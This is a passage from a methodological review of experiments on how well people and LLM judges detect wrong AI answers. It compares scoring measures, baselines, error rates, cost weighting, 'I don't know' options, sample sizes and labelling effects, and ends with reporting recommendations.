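| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
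| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without naming the answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The middle column has a looser standard for success than recovery. A person who starts with a wrong answer, sees different wrong advice and keeps their original answer counts as a success in the middle column but as a failure under Cohen's definition.

The ratio divides the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice, so 1 means that people follow both equally often. Highlighting and withholding the answer mostly made people follow both kinds of advice less often. Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (p = .04), and only on the LSAT questions. No addition improved it on the jars. Bo and colleagues compared several additions on two tasks, so this result could easily be due to chance. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly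 between the groups.

The ratio can also be higher for someone who is merely more cautious about following advice. Someone who follows 20% of correct advice and 10% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, while someone who follows 90% and 50% has a ratio of 1.8. Yet the gap between the two rates is 40 percentage points for the second person and only 10 for the first.

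## How the measurements differ and what each choice does to the score

The main experiments on error verifiability differ in almost every part of their design, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Study | Rater | Task | Share of wrong answers | Errors | Baseline | Response | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | People | Reviews, LSAT | 16%, 35% | Natural | AI's answer with confidence | Own answer | Accuracy |
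| González and colleagues | People | Factual questions | 50% | Natural | AI's answer, with or without confidence | Accept or reject | Accuracy, H and F |
| Si and colleagues | People | Fact-checking | 22% | Natural | Claim without AI verdict | True or false | Accuracy, time |
| Kim and colleagues | People | Factual questions | 50% | Chosen by researchers | AI's answer | Own answer | Agreement |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLM judges | Mathematics, factual questions | About 1% to 86% | Natural | AI's answer | Yes or no | v_bal |
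| Palod and colleagues | People | Exam problems | 50% | Natural | AI's answer | Yes or no | False trust |
| Lim and colleagues | People | Arithmetic, logic, facts | About 43% | Planted | None | Faulty step, "No error" or "I cannot determine" | False rejections, step located |
| Zhou and colleagues | People | Arithmetic | 90% | Planted | Ordinary text | Verdict and faulty step | Accuracy, step located |
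| Cohen and colleagues | People | RAVEN, LSAT | 40% | Natural | AI's answer | Own answer | Agreement, recovery |
| Shi and colleagues | People | Eight sets of oversight tasks | About 35% | Natural | No AI output | Own answer | Accuracy where the model is right and where it is wrong |

### The baseline

How much an explanation seems to help can depend on what it is compared with. In a study by González and colleagues, listeners were 18 points more accurate when given the system's confidence and a sentence from Wikipedia than when given only the answer, but the confidence alone accounts for 11 of those points.

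Comparing people who see an explanation with people working alone measures the value of the AI's answer as well as that of the explanation. On the RAVEN puzzles, people scored 32 points higher with an LLM explanation than alone, but they also scored 29 points higher than alone with only the AI's answer. Cohen and colleagues found that every kind of AI help beat working alone, but no kind differed significantly from any other.

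People working alone are the right baseline for deciding whether to show any AI output. To measure what a justification adds, researchers need a group that sees the same answers, and the same confidence figure if there is one, without the justification. Lim and colleagues had no such group, so they could compare six formats with each other but not with an answer alone.

### The share of wrong answers

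In an invented example, a rater judges 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, first without justifications and then with justifications in either a confident or a cautious style.

| Answers, grouped by the answer-only verdict | Number | Judged correctly, confident style | Judged correctly, cautious style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted at first (TP) | 80 | 74 | 66 |
| Correct, rejected at first (FN) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
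| Wrong, rejected at first (TN) | 40 | 26 | 35 |
| Wrong, accepted at first (FP) | 60 | 24 | 45 |

The same verdicts give these scores:

| Score | Confident style | Cautious style | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 90% | 70% | Confident |
| F | 50% | 20% | Cautious |
| H − F | 40 points | 50 points | Cautious |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 75% | Cautious |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.37 | Cautious |
| v_bal | 0.69 | 0.66 | Confident |
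| Raw accuracy, half the answers wrong | 70% | 75% | Cautious |
| Raw accuracy, 10% wrong | 86% | 71% | Confident |
| False trust, half the answers wrong | 36% | 22% | Cautious |
| False trust, 10% wrong | 5.8% | 3.1% | Cautious |

Balanced accuracy and v_bal rank the styles in opposite orders. With the cautious style, the rater recognizes only 4 of the 20 correct answers they had first rejected. Those 20 answers carry a quarter of the weight in v_bal but only a tenth in balanced accuracy.

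Which style scores higher on raw accuracy depends on the share of answers that are wrong. The confident style scores higher whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time. False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also changes with how often the model is wrong, but the style with the lower ratio of F to H always does better on it. The remaining scores do not depend on how often the model is wrong, as long as the way the rater judges correct answers and wrong answers doesn't change.

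### The cost of each mistake

None of these scores takes account of how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *b* the cost of rejecting a correct answer and *a* the cost of accepting a wrong one. The average cost per answer is then:

expected loss = p(1 − H)b + (1 − p)Fa

The next table applies this to 100 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, with *b* set to 1. It includes two readers who ignore the justifications.

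| Cost of accepting a wrong answer (a) | Confident style | Cautious style | Accept everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 24 | 33 | 30 | 90 |
| 20 | 109 | 67 | 200 | 90 |

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the reader does best to accept every answer, because with either style they reject more correct answers than wrong ones. The confident style is best when accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, and the cautious style is best when it is 20 times as bad. The cautious style becomes better than the confident one when accepting a wrong answer is more than six times as bad.

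Balanced accuracy is guaranteed to give the same ranking as expected loss only when *a* ÷ *b* equals *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). That ratio is 1 if half the answers are correct, 9 if 90% are, and 49 if 98% are. For an accurate model, equal weighting therefore treats accepting a wrong answer as much worse than rejecting a correct one. When the model is right 98% of the time, the cautious style still scores higher on balanced accuracy, but it has the lower expected loss only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 33 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The difference is clearly smaller than that for a film recommendation, so the cautious style is the wrong choice there.

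Equal weighting can also put too little weight on wrong answers. Suppose the answers are drug doses, 90% of them are correct, and accepting a wrong one is 100 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Lowering F by one point is then worth losing up to 11 points of H.

Palod and colleagues tried to account for some errors mattering more than others with an index called F0.5, which is unrelated to the false acceptance rate F. It combines H with precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and gives precision more weight. They report 0.606 for two-sided explanations and 0.589 for full traces. But the precision (57.9%) and H (76.0%) they report for traces give 0.608 under their formula, so the two kinds of explanation score about the same. If a paper reports H and F, readers can catch such slips and decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters.

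The formula omits the time people spend reading. Si and colleagues' participants took two and a half times as long with Wikipedia paragraphs as with ChatGPT's explanations. In some jobs, that extra time would matter more than a few points of accuracy.

### When people may say "I don't know"

Most of these experiments require a verdict or an answer, but in ordinary life a reader can leave a question open, look it up or ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes how often people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and always let them decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

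The table gives the share of questions that people left unanswered. For the last two columns, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they didn't answer.

| Experiment | No AI | AI advice | No AI, money at stake | AI advice, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: advice on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: the same, with stored AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
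| 2: confidence rating after each question | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. Without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI. In experiment 2, when money was at stake, people with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question and people without it lost about 1 cent, though declining every question would have avoided any loss.

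Forcing people to answer yes or no can hide this effect completely. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer. Without an explanation, 30 accept it, 30 reject it and 40 don't know. With an explanation, 48 accept it, 48 reject it and 4 don't know. If everyone has to choose and the undecided people's guesses split evenly, F is 50% both times and the explanation seems to do nothing. But when people can say they don't know, 18 more believe the wrong answer after seeing the explanation, and 36 fewer have a reason to look it up.

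Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of access to short AI answers, not of adding justifications to them. Their AI was also almost always wrong, so the results cannot show whether access to a reliable AI would reduce "I don't know" responses as much. With a reliable AI, it would often be sensible to answer instead of saying "I don't know".

Researchers who offer an "I don't know" option must decide how to count it. Tu and colleagues treated "uncertain" as a rejection, while Lim and colleagues left "I cannot determine" out of their figures for locating errors. It is clearest to report accepted, rejected and undecided answers separately.

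Asking for a probability, as Steyvers and colleagues did, also records how unsure people are. But asking people to rate their confidence may change how they respond. People without AI declined to answer least often in experiment 2, the only one with confidence ratings, and Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing.

### How many wrong answers a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new style of justification lowers F from 55% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, they need this many judgments of wrong answers in each condition:

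n = 7.85 × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] ÷ (F₁ − F₂)²

With F₁ at 0.55 and F₂ at 0.45, n is 7.85 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01, or about 390. A model that is right 98% of the time makes 390 errors in about 19,500 questions. Detecting a fall from 55% to 50% takes about 1,560 wrong answers, or about 78,000 questions for the same model.

The experiments in this field are much smaller. Palod and colleagues collected about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, which gave them roughly a 30% chance of detecting a 10-point fall. Finding no significant difference in a test that small is weak evidence that there is none.

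The formula also assumes that every judgment is independent. Suppose ten people judge each wrong answer, and the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same answer is 0.1. The required number of judgments is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, or about 740. Adding raters cannot make up for having only a few different wrong answers. Showing the same wrong answers in both conditions helps, because differences in difficulty between the answers then largely cancel.

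### Filling a test with errors

Researchers can avoid collecting tens of thousands of human judgments by oversampling errors. The model answers 19,500 questions, a program grades the answers, and people judge the 390 wrong answers and a similar number of correct ones. Researchers measure H and F on this balanced set, then use the model's real accuracy to calculate raw accuracy, false trust or expected loss.

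This works only if people's H and F stay the same when errors are rare, and research on visual search suggests they would not. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. People's d′, their ability to tell images with a target from images without one, did not reliably change.

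If the same happens with AI answers, where a wrong answer is the rare target and accepting an answer is like reporting no target, people would accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, when the AI is usually right. Suppose a balanced test gives an H of 90% and an F of 50%. If people's threshold for accepting an answer were half a standard deviation lower in ordinary use, H would be 96% and F would be 69%, so the balanced test would have made the justifications look considerably safer than they are.

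Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the share of wrong answers while keeping the justifications the same. The experiment would be simple, and it matters because so many tests use a 50% error rate.

Feedback affects the threshold too. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies where people learned after each image whether they had been right. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, asked people to identify cancerous blood cells in a set where 20% were cancerous. They mixed in other images that came with feedback, and people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of those images were cancerous than when 20% were. Practice questions or feedback could therefore change F even if the test questions stay the same.

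Earlier answers can also affect how carefully people check the next one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign of failure. They fixed 12 of 24 such mistakes right after a task that visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A test with many errors may therefore keep people unusually alert, although these samples are small.

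Combining several people's verdicts does not solve the problem. Epping and colleagues also analyzed an experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. If three people judge independently, the majority misses an error 65% of the time when each person has a 60% chance of missing it, but only 22% of the time when each has a 30% chance. F for a committee, like those in the study by Shi and colleagues, is therefore a different quantity from F for one reader.

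Zhu and colleagues gave their LLM judges each answer in a separate exchange, so the share of errors in the test could not affect the verdicts. Errors can therefore be oversampled with such judges, but the judges cannot reproduce any drop in vigilance that people would show.

Researchers who oversample should draw at random from the model's own mistakes, which preserves their usual mix of types and difficulty.

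### The name on the answer

Comparing two models' justifications can mix up the effects of the text, the errors and the models' reputations. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing identical justifications across models. One way to do this is to show the same answer and justification under different model names, so that any difference in H or F comes from the name.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, similarly tested the effect of authorship labels. They asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, on a five-point scale. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labeled as human-written, 2.53 when labeled as AI-written, and 2.40 without a label. Ratings of sound comments hardly depended on the label, so the human label made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

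The three LLM judges in that study gave similar ratings whatever the label, but other judges' ratings vary more with the label. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the overall score for Claude's texts fell from 60% when they were labeled as Claude's to about 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's.

In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the file name. The average effects were small, mostly 0.1 to 0.2 points, but some effects on individual documents were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one document 0.56 points lower when the file name mentioned Claude than when it mentioned a rival, and another 0.75 points higher. Popov collected 10,944 scores, which measure the effects on these four documents precisely but give little idea of what would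 happen with others.

None of these three studies measured judgments of whether an answer was correct, so the effect of a model's name on H and F is still unknown. Researchers should hide the name from both people and judges if they want to study only the text, and show it if they want to predict how users will respond to a product.

### What to report

With the following information, readers could recalculate most of the scores above and judge how far a result applies to their own situation:

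- The numbers of accepted, rejected and undecided verdicts in each condition, separately for correct and wrong answers.
- The same numbers for an answer-only condition, with the same confidence figure if the other raters saw one. For v_bal, also the number of answers in each of the four cells.
- The share of wrong answers in the test and in ordinary use, along with anything raters learned about it from instructions, practice or feedback.
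- The origin of the errors, how the researchers selected them, and how many different wrong answers the raters saw.
- The exact question, the permitted replies, the time limit and the payment for each outcome.
- The raters' relevant knowledge or, for an LLM judge, the model, the prompt and whether it reasoned before each verdict.
- Any model name or authorship label on the answers.
- Error margins for H and F that allow for repeated judgments by the same person and of the same answer.
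- The expected loss for at least two ratios of *a* to *b*, next to the loss from accepting everything and from rejecting everything.
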